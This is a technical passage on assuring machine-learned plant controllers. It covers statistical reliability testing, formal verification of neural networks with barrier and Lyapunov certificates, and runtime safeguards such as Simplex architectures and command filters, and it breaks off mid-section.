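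A regulator is unlikely to accept a safety system with a known fault, however well it performs on average. Developers must fix the fault, which creates a new version. Littlewood and Wright (1997) show in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that requiring the new version to pass the original test from the beginning can be too lenient, because even a poor system will eventually pass if its owner can keep trying.

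This is a particular problem for machine learning, where producing a new version may take only some computer time. Suppose a developer trains 100 controllers that each fail once in 1,000 demands, and gives each one the 4,603-demand test. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. An approver should therefore ask how many versions failed before one passed.

Littlewood and Wright propose a rule that takes the earlier failure into account. To support a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000 demands, the original test needs 4,602 clean demands. If the system fails on the first demand, the repaired version needs 6,634, and if it fails on the 1,000th, 5,635. A failure on the last demand reduces the next test to 2,033, because most of the evidence was good. But the rule does not account for the possibility that a repair introduces a new fault. For a learned controller, it would therefore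 be safer to use the rule only when it makes the next test longer.

### Controllers that run all the time

For a controller, the target is a maximum rate of dangerous failures per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), so showing with 99% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ takes about 4.6/λ hours of testing without a failure. The least demanding level that IEC 61508 sets for continuously acting safety functions is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, which would take about 460,000 hours, or 53 years, to demonstrate. Civil aviation uses a stricter limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which would take about 4.6 billion hours, or 525,000 years, to demonstrate.

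In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 study for NASA, Butler and Finelli examined the obvious ways around this, including testing many copies at once. They calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

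Another idea is to fix bugs as they appear and project the improvement forward. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed the first six bugs. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the aviation target. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs rarely cause failures.

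Redundancy looks more promising, but separately written programs can still fail together because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Suppose three teams each write a program that fails once in 100,000 hours, and the programs vote, so that the system fails only when two are wrong at once. If the failures were independent, that would happen only about once in several billion hours. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testers can't easily rule out such failures, since a century of testing would probably reveal none if they happened once in ten million hours. Networks trained on the same data could easily share a weakness, so voting among them deserves the same suspicion.

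Butler and Finelli found an exception that suits protection systems. If real demands are rare but a computer can simulate each one quickly, testing can cover many years of operation in a much shorter time. Assuming a tenth of a second per test, they calculated that testing would take 1.14 million years for a system that gets ten inputs a second but only 16 days for one that gets an input once a month. They considered such figures optimistic, since systems with less frequent inputs usually do more work on each one and someone must also judge whether every answer is right. Even so, a learned trip function is a much more realistic candidate for statistical testing than a controller that issues commands all day.

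Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that changes with evidence. An observer who starts with no information and sees a system run for t₀ hours without failing should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a controller that has run for a year without failing has, on this evidence alone, a 50:50 chance of surviving another year.

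They argued that even if software is very reliable, nobody can know how reliable it is until it has been used for a long time, and that designers should arrange plants so that safety doesn't depend on knowing this. British nuclear guidance at the time followed this approach. A safety case could not assume that software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed.

### How Sizewell B was tested

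Sizewell B, a pressurized water reactor on England's east coast, has a computer-based primary protection system with about 100,000 lines of code. A much simpler hard-wired system backs it up. The original target for the computer-based system was one failure in 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood, the consensus was that the evidence fell short of this target but was sufficient to claim one in 1,000. Engineers re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that this was acceptable.

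The evidence for the licence included code analysis and extensive testing. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes tests on a representative set of the equipment, using a test rig from Rolls-Royce and Associates. But the licensing tests did not match the frequencies of real demands, so nobody could calculate a failure probability from them.

The protection system also went through a separate statistical test. Littlewood and Wright appear to describe this test, though they don't name the plant. The utility volunteered to show the regulator that the system met the one-in-1,000 target. A simulator would generate the sensor readings for 5,000 demands, and the system had to shut the reactor down and keep it safe every time. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) also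 reports 5,000 simulated demands for Sizewell B.

Littlewood, however, reports that Sizewell B was tested with 46,000 demands, the number needed to claim a failure probability of one in 10,000. This is hard to reconcile with the figure of 5,000. The lower figure fits the claim finally made for the plant and is safer to rely on. By the formula, 5,000 demands without a failure give 99.3% confidence that the failure probability is no worse than one in 1,000, but only 39% confidence that it is no worse than one in 10,000.

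Statistical testing is only one part of the British approach. In slides for the reactor operator EDF Energy, Kuball (2024) lists many options for independent assessment, including black-box testing (checking outputs without looking inside the program), code analysis, commissioning tests and records of earlier use. According to a research report for ONR, no single method is enough to estimate software reliability accurately.

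A trip system is also unusually convenient to test. Bishop and Povyakalo list the conditions that IEC 61508 attaches to the calculation. The tests must follow the distribution of real demands, the runs must be independent, there must be an adequate way to spot a failure, and the system must pass more than 100 tests without failing any. A protection system normally resets after each trip, so one run doesn't affect the next, and the correct response to nearly every simulated accident is to trip.

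A controller fits these conditions less well. Many controllers carry information from one moment to the next, as a PID rule does with its accumulated error, so a thousand successive readings from one smooth afternoon are not a thousand independent tests. The tester needs to treat a whole episode as one test, such as an hour of simulated operation from a randomly chosen starting condition. There is also usually no single correct valve position, so the tester has to define failure by what happens to the plant, such as the tank's level going above 2.8 metres.

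### Tests that resemble the plant's future

The condition about real demands is the hardest to meet. The formula assumes that testers draw their cases from the operational profile, which describes the situations the system will encounter in service and how often each occurs. If they do, they don't need to know where the faults are. A fault that affects one real demand in 500 will affect about one test in 500, whatever combination of readings triggers it.

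Bishop and Povyakalo show how much a wrong profile can matter. In their example, a protection system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of demand, which gives 95% confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands. One class made up only 0.2% of the profile, so it received six tests. A system that failed on 39% of demands in that class would still have a 5% chance of passing all six. If the class turns out to make up 10.2% of real demands, multiplying 39% by 10.2% gives an overall failure probability of about 4%, so the same tests support a claim 40 times weaker than the original.

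Extra tests can protect against this. Adding 300 tests to the rare class brings the limit back to about 2.2 failures in 1,000 demands. Adding 300 to every class restores the original claim and takes 1,500 more tests, which is a modest number. This works only if engineers have thought of the class and the error in its frequency is no bigger than they allowed for.

May, Hughes and Lunn (1995) point out in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software* that a simulator must produce readings that could occur in the plant and produce them with the right frequencies. An account of the University of Bristol's work in REF 2021, Britain's national research assessment, describes the same problem. The statistics were already available, but researchers needed new models of events such as reactor accidents and new ways to sample them at random. Work for the NRC derives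 test inputs from the accident sequences in a plant's risk assessment. This gives a reasoned set of frequencies for known accidents, but it can't include accidents that the risk assessment left out.

The assumption is even weaker for a learned controller. Developers often train the controller in a simulator, and it may rely on details that the simulator gets wrong. Testing it in the same simulator won't reveal the resulting failures. A controller also affects its own operational profile. If it keeps a tank fuller than its predecessor did, the tank will reach high levels more often, and the old controller's records will understate how often this happens. Retraining can change the profile as well as the controller's responses, even if the plant stays the same.

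Operators and other automatic equipment may adapt too, for example by handing the controller harder conditions once they trust it. An approver should therefore ask where the test frequencies came from and compare them with those seen in the controller's first months of service.

### Whether prior evidence or simulation can shorten the task

Engineers know something about a new controller before they test it, including its design, its training and the team that built it, and Bayesian statistics can take account of that knowledge. The simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model treats prior belief as equivalent to b failure-free hours before the test starts. After t₀ hours of testing without a failure, the chance of running another t hours without one is (b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t).

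The credit shortens the test, but someone has to justify that credit. If the developer wants a 50:50 chance of a million hours without failure and is willing to test for 1,000 hours, b must be 999,000. Nearly all the confidence then comes from what the developer believed before the test.

A good record with similar products is one possible justification. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves a one-in-12 chance that the next product falls short. Learned controllers have hardly any record in nuclear plants, and it isn't clear that success with a chemical tank should count in full towards a reactor. Mathematical proof could justify a larger credit, as far as it applies to the real plant.

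Faster simulation is a better answer now than it was in 1993. If 1,000 computers each simulate a plant at 100 times real speed, they complete 4.6 billion hours in a little over five years. With 100,000 computers, the job takes about 19 days. Butler and Finelli's totals still hold, but for a small network and a simple plant model, computing time alone no longer makes the test impossible.

Doubt about the simulator remains. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits a type of event that makes up a tenth of real demands, and suppose the controller would fail on every one of them. This possibility alone adds 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, to the probability of failure. Running the same simulator for longer doesn't reduce that figure. For a target of one in a million, engineers would need more confidence in their model of the plant than any number of simulated hours can provide.

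Prior knowledge is more promising when applied to something simpler than the controller. Littlewood considers a complex primary safety system with a simple backup. Suppose testing supports a failure probability of one in 10,000 for the primary system, and engineers are 99% sure that the backup's design contains no faults. If a flaw in the backup is unrelated to failures of the primary system, the chance that design faults defeat both on a given demand is at most 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. Testing the primary system takes about 46,000 demands, compared with 4.6 million for testing the whole arrangement directly. The rest of the argument depends on the backup, which may be simple enough for people to understand completely.

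## Proving properties of a neural-network controller

Testing tries only some of a controller's possible inputs, so it can miss one that produces a dangerous command. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated property for every input in a given region. For a neural network, the property is usually that no input in the region produces a forbidden output. Engineers don't need an operational profile for such a proof, because it holds regardless of how often each input occurs. The proof also covers combinations of readings in the region that never appeared in the training data. Tools now routinely produce these proofs for small networks, but it is harder to prove properties of a network and a plant acting on each other over time.

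### Bounding a network's output

Verification tools work best on networks that use the rectified linear unit function, ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit is one of the network's weighted sums with ReLU applied to it.

A very small network might take one input x, between −1 and 1, and output a command u = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which must never exceed 1.5.

The simplest method, interval bounds, carries a range of values through each step. Since x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of ReLU(−x), so their sum lies between 0 and 2, which doesn't prove that u stays below 1.5. The bound is loose because the method ignores that both units depend on the same x and can't both equal 1 at once. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that interval bounds often become too loose to be useful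 over large regions.

Splitting the problem into cases recovers the lost information. If x is zero or positive, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs x, so u = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so u is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which proves that u never exceeds 1.

Each unit that could be on or off doubles the number of cases, so 300 such units give 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The general problem is NP-hard, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out, so no known method is fast on every network. Practical tools try to rule out most cases without examining each one.

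Linear bounds preserve the dependence on x. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (−x + 1)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and leaves 1, which proves that u = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1 without any splitting.

In a larger network the lines fit less closely, and the slack builds up from layer to layer. Current tools therefore combine linear bounds with splitting, a procedure called branch and bound. The tool first computes bounds for the whole region. If these are inconclusive, it splits the region, or splits on whether a particular unit is on or off, and computes new bounds for each part. The lines fit better on smaller parts, so the tool can soon discard most of them. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a leading tool, α,β-CROWN, handles tens of thousands of parts at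 once on a graphics processor.

A verification run can prove the property, find a counterexample (an input that breaks it), or time out and leave the question open.

### From the network to the plant

A proof that a tank won't overflow has to include a model of the plant, because a valve command within its limit can still be wrong for the tank's current level. Engineers can combine the model and the controller into one function g, which maps the state x at one control step to the state g(x) at the next.

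One approach is to compute *reachable sets*. A verification tool takes all the allowed starting states, works out every state that could follow one step later, and repeats the calculation from there. The exact sets are usually too complicated to store, so the tool encloses each one in a simpler shape. If none of these shapes touches the unsafe region, the plant is safe for the number of steps computed.

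In the earlier tank example, let e be the height of the level above its target in centimetres. The rule changes the inflow by 0.1 litres a second for each centimetre of error, which moves the level back by 0.6e over a minute and leaves an error of 0.4e. A level that starts within 50 centimetres of the target is therefore within 20 after one minute and within 8 after two.

A naive interval calculation treats e and 0.6e as unrelated numbers. It adds a range of ±50 to a range of ±30 and gets ±80, then ±128 a minute later, which is beyond the rim at 100. The tank was never in danger, but the bounds are now too wide to prove that. This is the same loss of information as in the ReLU example, and in a loop it compounds at every step.

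Reachable sets also cover only a limited time, while a plant may run for decades. To prove a property for unlimited time, engineers look for a function of the state whose behaviour over a single step guarantees that the property holds at all later steps.

A *Lyapunov function*, V, shows that the state settles at its set point. It has to meet two conditions, which Li and colleagues give as follows:

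- V is 0 at the set point and positive everywhere else.
- V(g(x)) is smaller than V(x) at every state except the set point.

V acts as a measure of distance from the set point, and it shrinks at every step. For the tank, V = e² works, because each minute reduces it to 16% of its previous value. If a tool has checked the conditions only within some region, the guarantee covers a smaller set of starting states. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) defines that set as the states with V below a limit c, all of which must lie inside the checked region. Since V keeps falling, a state that starts in the set can never leave it.

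A *barrier certificate*, B, shows that the plant never enters an unsafe region, whether or not it settles. One common version has three conditions:

- B is 0 or less at every allowed starting state.
- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- If B(x) is 0 or less, then B(g(x)) is 0 or less too.

The plant starts on the safe side of the boundary, and no step can take it across. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) calls the safe side an invariant set, meaning that the plant never leaves it once inside. For a tank that starts within 50 centimetres of its target, B = |e| − 50 meets all three conditions.

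Of the two faulty controllers in the tank example, B had the lower average error, but a barrier proof succeeds only for A. Controller A lets in 2% too much water, so the next error is 0.388e + 1.2. From anywhere within 50 centimetres of the target, the level is within 20.6 centimetres a minute later, so the barrier proof succeeds. (V = e² fails for this controller because the level settles 2 centimetres above the target, and V would have to measure distance from that level.) Controller B opens the valve fully on some rare reading, which adds 180 centimetres in a minute. No barrier proof can succeed while that reading is in the region, and a tool that reaches a definite answer will return it as a counterexample.

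Finding V or B by hand is difficult for a complicated plant, so researchers often train a second network to serve as the certificate. They then verify both networks and the plant model as one large formula. When the tool finds a counterexample, they add it to the training data, retrain and verify again.

The Lyapunov conditions are hard to check near the set point, because V barely decreases there and a tool can't distinguish a tiny decrease from none. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) addresses this for a controller that levitates an iron ball. An automatic solver proved the conditions over a wider region, and a classical stability calculation covered the area right around the set point.

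Another option is to split the proof in two, as *Vancomycert* (2026) does for a drug-delivery controller. The first proof shows that any controller that obeys a certain limit keeps the plant safe indefinitely. The second shows that the network obeys that limit. In the tank, the level stays below the rim for the next minute if the inflow is less than 10 + (100 − e)/6 litres a second. A controller that keeps the inflow below this limit at every reading will never overflow the tank, whatever else it does. The tool then has to check only a single step of the network, which is the kind of check it does best.

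### What the tools can prove today

The standard example of network verification is the 2017 work on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished.

The ACAS Xu networks are now an easy test for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

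The table shows the best result on four sets of questions from the competition. The time limits are averages. A question counts as settled if it ended in a proof or a counterexample.

| Task | Network | Property | Time limit | Settled | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 weights, 5 inputs | No forbidden advice | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 | 139 |
| Flying a quadrotor drone | 275 weights, 6 inputs | Lyapunov conditions | About 30 seconds | 80 of 80 | 68 |
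| Safety certificates for small control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 weights, 2 to 6 inputs | Barrier conditions | About 90 seconds | 12 of 12 | 6 |
| Setting power-grid output | 4,000 to 680,000 weights, 22 to 402 inputs | Grid limits hold within a tolerance | 10 minutes | 68 of 69 | 62 |

Only two of the 13 tools proved any of the quadrotor properties, so success still depends on the choice of tool. The field is growing quickly, though. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 main sets of questions, and the 2026 competition had 24 main sets.

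The number of weights in a neural network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The best tool proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights, where each property was about whether small changes to one picture could alter the answer. The best tool settled only 38 of 60 much harder questions about other image classifiers. Difficulty also depends on the size of the input region and how developers trained the network. A plant controller has few inputs, which helps, but a useful proof has to cover a large part of their range.

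Results are more modest when the proof must cover the plant as well as the controller. In the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) ran four tools on 12 closed-loop tasks. The controllers had at most 1,000 units and five hidden layers.

| Task | Controller | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance | 5 layers of 20 units | 5 seconds | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
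| Quadrotor reaches and holds a height | 3 layers of 64 units | 5 seconds | Two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Robot avoids an obstacle and reaches its goal | 2 layers of 64 units | 6 seconds | Two tools proved it, in 2.2 and 6.9 minutes |
| Spacecraft obeys a speed limit while docking | 2 layers of 256 units | 40 seconds | No tool proved it |

In the docking task, simulations looked stable but the computed reachable set grew without limit, as in the careless tank calculation. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the speed limit, which depends non-linearly on the distance to the other craft. They found essentially the same successes and failures as in 2025, although one tool had become much faster, taking 14 minutes instead of 40 to complete its proof for a double pendulum.

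None of the 12 tasks is a reactor or a chemical process. Many industrial processes change more slowly than a drone, so a controller takes fewer steps per hour and the bounds have fewer chances to grow. But a power plant has far more state variables than the quadrotor model's 12, and its operators need assurance that covers years of operation. An approver should therefore expect a proof for a small part of a plant, such as one tank or cooling loop, before one for a whole reactor.

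### Controllers that are built for proof

Developers can make verification easier by planning for it before training. The simplest step is to use a small network with few inputs. They can also train the network on sets of states instead of single states, which makes it less likely to respond very differently to nearly equal readings.

Sasaki and colleagues tested the second idea on the robot that avoids an obstacle. One tool took 412 seconds to verify a controller with ordinary training and 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size with set-based training. Another tool could not verify the first controller but verified the second in eight seconds. However, training for provable behaviour can reduce performance. In one group of image classifiers in the 2026 competition, a network trained to tolerate small changes in each pixel was right 84% of the time, while a network of the same design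 trained to tolerate changes four times as large was right 57% of the time.

A more radical option is to start from a control law that engineers already understand. Braniff and Tian (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, do this with model predictive control, a method widely used in the process industries. It uses a model of the plant to choose the sequence of commands predicted to perform best within stated limits. For a linear model, engineers can solve the problem in advance. The solution, called a piecewise affine law, divides the possible states into regions with flat boundaries, and in each region the command is a fixed weighted sum of the readings plus a constant.

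Braniff and Tian set the weights of a network so that it reproduces this law exactly, which shows that neural networks are not inherently imprecise. The first layers identify the current region and the later ones apply its formula. Because the match is exact, the law's proofs of stability also apply to the network. An engineer can check that commands stay below a limit by evaluating each region's formula at the region's corners, because an affine formula over a bounded region with flat sides always reaches its largest value at a corner.

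The inherited proofs apply to the linear model, but real plants are rarely linear. In a test on a simulated pendulum, the exact network controlled eight of ten starting conditions very well, with a control cost below 2 each. The other two had costs of about 1,350 each, presumably because the pendulum behaved too differently from its linear model. After 50 more rounds of training with added adjustable layers, those two costs fell to about 127, while the other eight hardly changed.

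The further training improved performance but weakened the assurance. Braniff and Tian also tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor, where it did significantly better than a standard reinforcement-learning method, especially at staying within safety limits. However, they say that their small, cautious updates give only heuristic confidence that the controller won't get worse. An approver could accept the original network based on its proofs, but would need to verify the trained version again. This takes less time than repeating a statistical test, since a tool may need only minutes for a small network.

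### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. The proof for the car in the closed-loop competition concerns one manoeuvre, in which the car in front brakes in a set way and the car behind starts at between 30 and 30.2 metres a second. It does not cover a car that cuts in from another lane. Similarly, a controller proved never to open a valve too far could still shut off cooling. Engineers can reduce this risk by deriving the properties from the plant's hazard analysis and by preferring barrier certificates, which concern the dangerous outcome itself, but they may still overlook a hazard.

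The plant model can also be wrong. The tank's inflow limit allows a controller to let in 18 litres a second when the level is 50 centimetres above target. That is safe while the pump draws out 10 litres a second. If the pump stops, the level rises 108 centimetres in the next minute and the tank overflows, even though the proof contained no mistake.

The usual reply is to include the fault in the model. If the inflow stays below (100 − e)/6 litres a second, the tank won't overflow whether or not the pump runs. The original rule and controller A both meet this stricter limit. Engineers can treat sensor errors in the same way. If the level reading may be wrong by up to 5 centimetres, the original rule still brings any level within 50 centimetres of the target to within 23 centimetres of it one minute later. But a stuck sensor can be wrong by much more, and a proof covers only the faults and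 errors in its model.

Small modelling choices can change whether a controller passes verification. Three tools in the closed-loop competition proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its target range in time. The fourth modelled the controller as acting continuously instead of 20 times a second, and reported that it fails. The model of the plant may also be uncertain. In the quadrotor questions from the 2026 network competition, this model is another neural network, trained to imitate the drone's motion. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), most methods for learned barrier certificates assume full knowledge of the system. Engineers therefore need to compare the model with plant data and allow for the largest differences they find.

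A proof about a controller also may not hold on the computer that runs it. Many verification tools assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after each operation, and the result can depend on the order of the operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which a computer using standard double-precision numbers can evaluate as 0 if it adds first, but as 1 if it subtracts first. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that such differences are large enough to invalidate many of the verification tools' proofs.

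One remedy is to verify the code that will run on the plant's computer, including its rounding, although few studies have done this. A simpler precaution is to prove a stricter limit than the plant needs. If a valve must never open beyond 50%, a proof that it never opens beyond 49% leaves room for rounding errors, provided engineers can show the errors are smaller than the margin.

Verification tools also contain bugs. In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions and gave one incorrect result. Another established tool settled 2,637 and gave 94 incorrect results. An approver can ask for two tools with separate code to reach the same answer. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to write out each proof so that an independent program can check it, which would make the original tool's reliability much less important. That would also help with tools written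 by AI. Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, settled 3,108 questions with no incorrect results, and its developers built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code.

Proofs of this kind are far out of reach for large language models. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length, and a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁹⁴ requests only 20 pieces long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every input, so a proof is practical only if the allowed inputs have a simple structure. Current work on the internals of such models covers only small pieces. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds for parts of the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, and only for inputs very close to chosen examples.

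If a language model only writes a PLC program, engineers need to verify only the program, not the model. They can use model checking, a method developed for ordinary software that automatically searches all the program's reachable states.

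## Limiting an unproven controller with safeguards and human supervision

So far, engineers can prove learned controllers safe only for small parts of a plant. A plant can still be safe with an unproven controller if simpler equipment stops the controller's mistakes before they do harm. Engineers then have to prove the simpler equipment safe instead of the controller. That equipment has an easier job because it only has to keep the plant out of danger, not run it well.

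*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the unreliable controller was a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a tight turn in an F-16 fighter. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS, an automatic system that predicts collisions with the ground, levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

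Auto GCAS did this without any information about why the pilot had stopped flying. Similarly, the argument for a guard around a learned controller doesn't depend on how the controller works, so engineers don't have to repeat it each time they retrain the network. Hobbs and colleagues still treat such guards as an addition to confidence in the controller, not a substitute for it.

### Fixed limits on commands

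The simplest guard is a fixed limit, such as a maximum value in conventional software or a mechanical stop on a valve. In the earlier tank example, the fully open valve lets in 40 litres a second, and one bad command from controller B overflows the tank in 33 seconds. If engineers fitted a narrower pipe that passed at most 12 litres a second, the level could rise by only 0.2 centimetres a second, because the pump removes 10 litres a second. A bad command would then raise the level by 12 centimetres before the next command a minute later, which, if correct, would begin to lower it. Even with the valve stuck open, the tank would take more than eight minutes to overflow.

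But if the plant sometimes draws 20 litres a second from the tank, the narrow pipe can't refill it fast enough, and the tank runs dry in about four minutes. If the liquid is a coolant, the guard has replaced one hazard with another. A fixed limit is enough on its own only if every command within it is safe in every state the plant can reach. Adelard thinks engineers can show this only for simple outputs or physically confined equipment.

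Adelard also points out that a random number generator behind the same limits would pass the same check. The limits may make the risk tolerable, but the applicant still has to show that the AI does the job better than conventional equipment would.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

A guard that takes account of the plant's state can allow the controller more freedom. The best-known design is Simplex, which dates from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes its three parts. An advanced controller, which may use machine learning, normally runs the plant. A baseline controller, simple enough to verify, is ready to take over. A decision module, which engineers also verify, switches to the baseline controller before the plant leaves its safe region.

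The switch has to happen before any limit is broken, because physical systems take time to respond. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. A car travelling at speed v with maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 100 miles an hour, with a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, that is about 125 metres, so the brakes must come on at least that far from the wall.

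*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes between admissible states, which break no limit now, and recoverable states, from which the baseline controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. The decision module has to switch to that controller while the plant is still in a recoverable state.

In the tank with the original wide pipe, suppose the valve closes steadily, taking 20 seconds from fully open. The inflow then takes 15 seconds to fall from 40 litres a second to 10, which matches the outflow. During that time the inflow exceeds the outflow by an average of 15 litres a second, so 225 litres accumulate and the level rises 22.5 centimetres. The rim is 100 centimetres above the target, so a fully open valve must start closing by the time the level is 77.5 centimetres above the target, or the tank will overflow.

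The decision module also needs a margin for the time between its checks. A common method is to shrink the recoverable region by the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the time step. If the module checks every ten seconds, the level can rise 30 centimetres between checks, so the module must switch at 47.5 centimetres. In the worst case, the level is just below 47.5 at one check, reaches 77.5 by the next, and peaks at the rim. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, uses a larger margin. It switches unless the system is sure to stay safe for the next two monitoring periods, whatever the advanced controller does. For the tank, that would lower the switching point to 17.5 centimetres.

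Switching this early leaves much of the tank unused, because the switching level is set as if the valve were always fully open. A module that checks each command before passing it on can switch later. At an inflow of 12 litres a second, the level rises 2 centimetres before the next check and 0.1 centimetres while the valve closes, so the module could wait until the level reaches 97.9 centimetres. But the safety argument then also depends on the valve responding correctly to commands.

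In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this waste by calculating recoverable regions in advance for several backup controllers. The decision module then uses the regions that fit the current conditions. They tested the method on a wheeled robot that followed a path. The advanced controller was a neural network trained to imitate examples. The robot stayed safe, and the decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. However, the calculation tracked only the robot's sideways and heading errors. A power plant has far more variables, which makes the regions much harder to compute.

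The system also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. If the learned controller took over as soon as the level fell below 47.5 centimetres, it might repeat the bad command, and the two controllers would alternate until the valve wore out. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module waits until the baseline controller has stabilized the system. Alternatively, the baseline controller could stay in charge until an operator has found out what went wrong.

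The safety guarantee holds only if the baseline controller and decision module run in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee is lost if an operating-system fault crashes either one. Separate hardware helps, as does a valve that springs shut when its signal stops.

Simplex also needs a baseline controller that works, but this controller may only have to close a valve and stop a pump, not keep the process running. Simplex could therefore be used even where a conventional PID controller could not do the job, as with Bye's chemical tank. Nuclear reactors are harder because the core keeps producing heat after fission stops, and the baseline controller has to keep removing that heat.

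### Correcting a command without taking over

A shield checks each command from a learned controller and replaces any that is unsafe, but leaves the controller in charge. Engineers often use shields while a reinforcement-learning controller is still training, so that its experiments don't damage equipment. They should then keep the shield in place after training, because the controller may never have learned to avoid the commands that the shield replaced.

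A barrier-function filter does this for commands that can take any value in a range. It uses a function like the barrier certificates in the previous section to determine which commands are allowed, then picks the allowed command closest to the controller's original command.

For the tank, let h be the distance in centimetres between the level and the rim. One possible rule is that no command may use up more than half of h. An inflow of q litres a second raises the level by 6(q − 10) centimetres in a minute, so the filter requires:

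6(q − 10) ≤ h/2, or q ≤ 10 + h/12

At the target level, h is 100 and the limit is 18.3 litres a second. If controller B commands 40, the filter passes 18.3, and the level rises 50 centimetres instead of 180. The limit is then 14.2, so if B repeats the command, the level rises another 25 centimetres. The level keeps getting closer to the rim but never reaches it. The filter leaves correct commands near the target unchanged.

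Researchers disagree about how smoothly these filters work. Hobbs and colleagues consider them smoother than Simplex, because a filter adjusts commands gradually while Simplex switches abruptly. Jäger and colleagues object that near the boundary, small fluctuations can repeatedly turn the filter's constraint on and off, which wears out equipment. How smoothly a filter works probably depends on how noisy the readings are.

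Jäger and colleagues also warn that a filter for a complicated system has to solve an optimization problem in every control cycle. It may not finish in time, or there may be no command that satisfies all the constraints. The tank's filter needs one line of arithmetic and avoids both problems. For a larger plant, an approver should ask what happens when the filter fails to produce a command, and whether the plant then shuts down safely.

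Engineers can also put a guard one level higher, between the AI's requests and the conventional controllers that carry them out. Dave, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors*, simulated this for a hypothetical 320-megawatt reactor cooled by molten salt. Their "reference governor" predicts the effect of each requested set point and accepts all, part or none of the change:

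new set point = old set point + κ × (requested set point − old set point)

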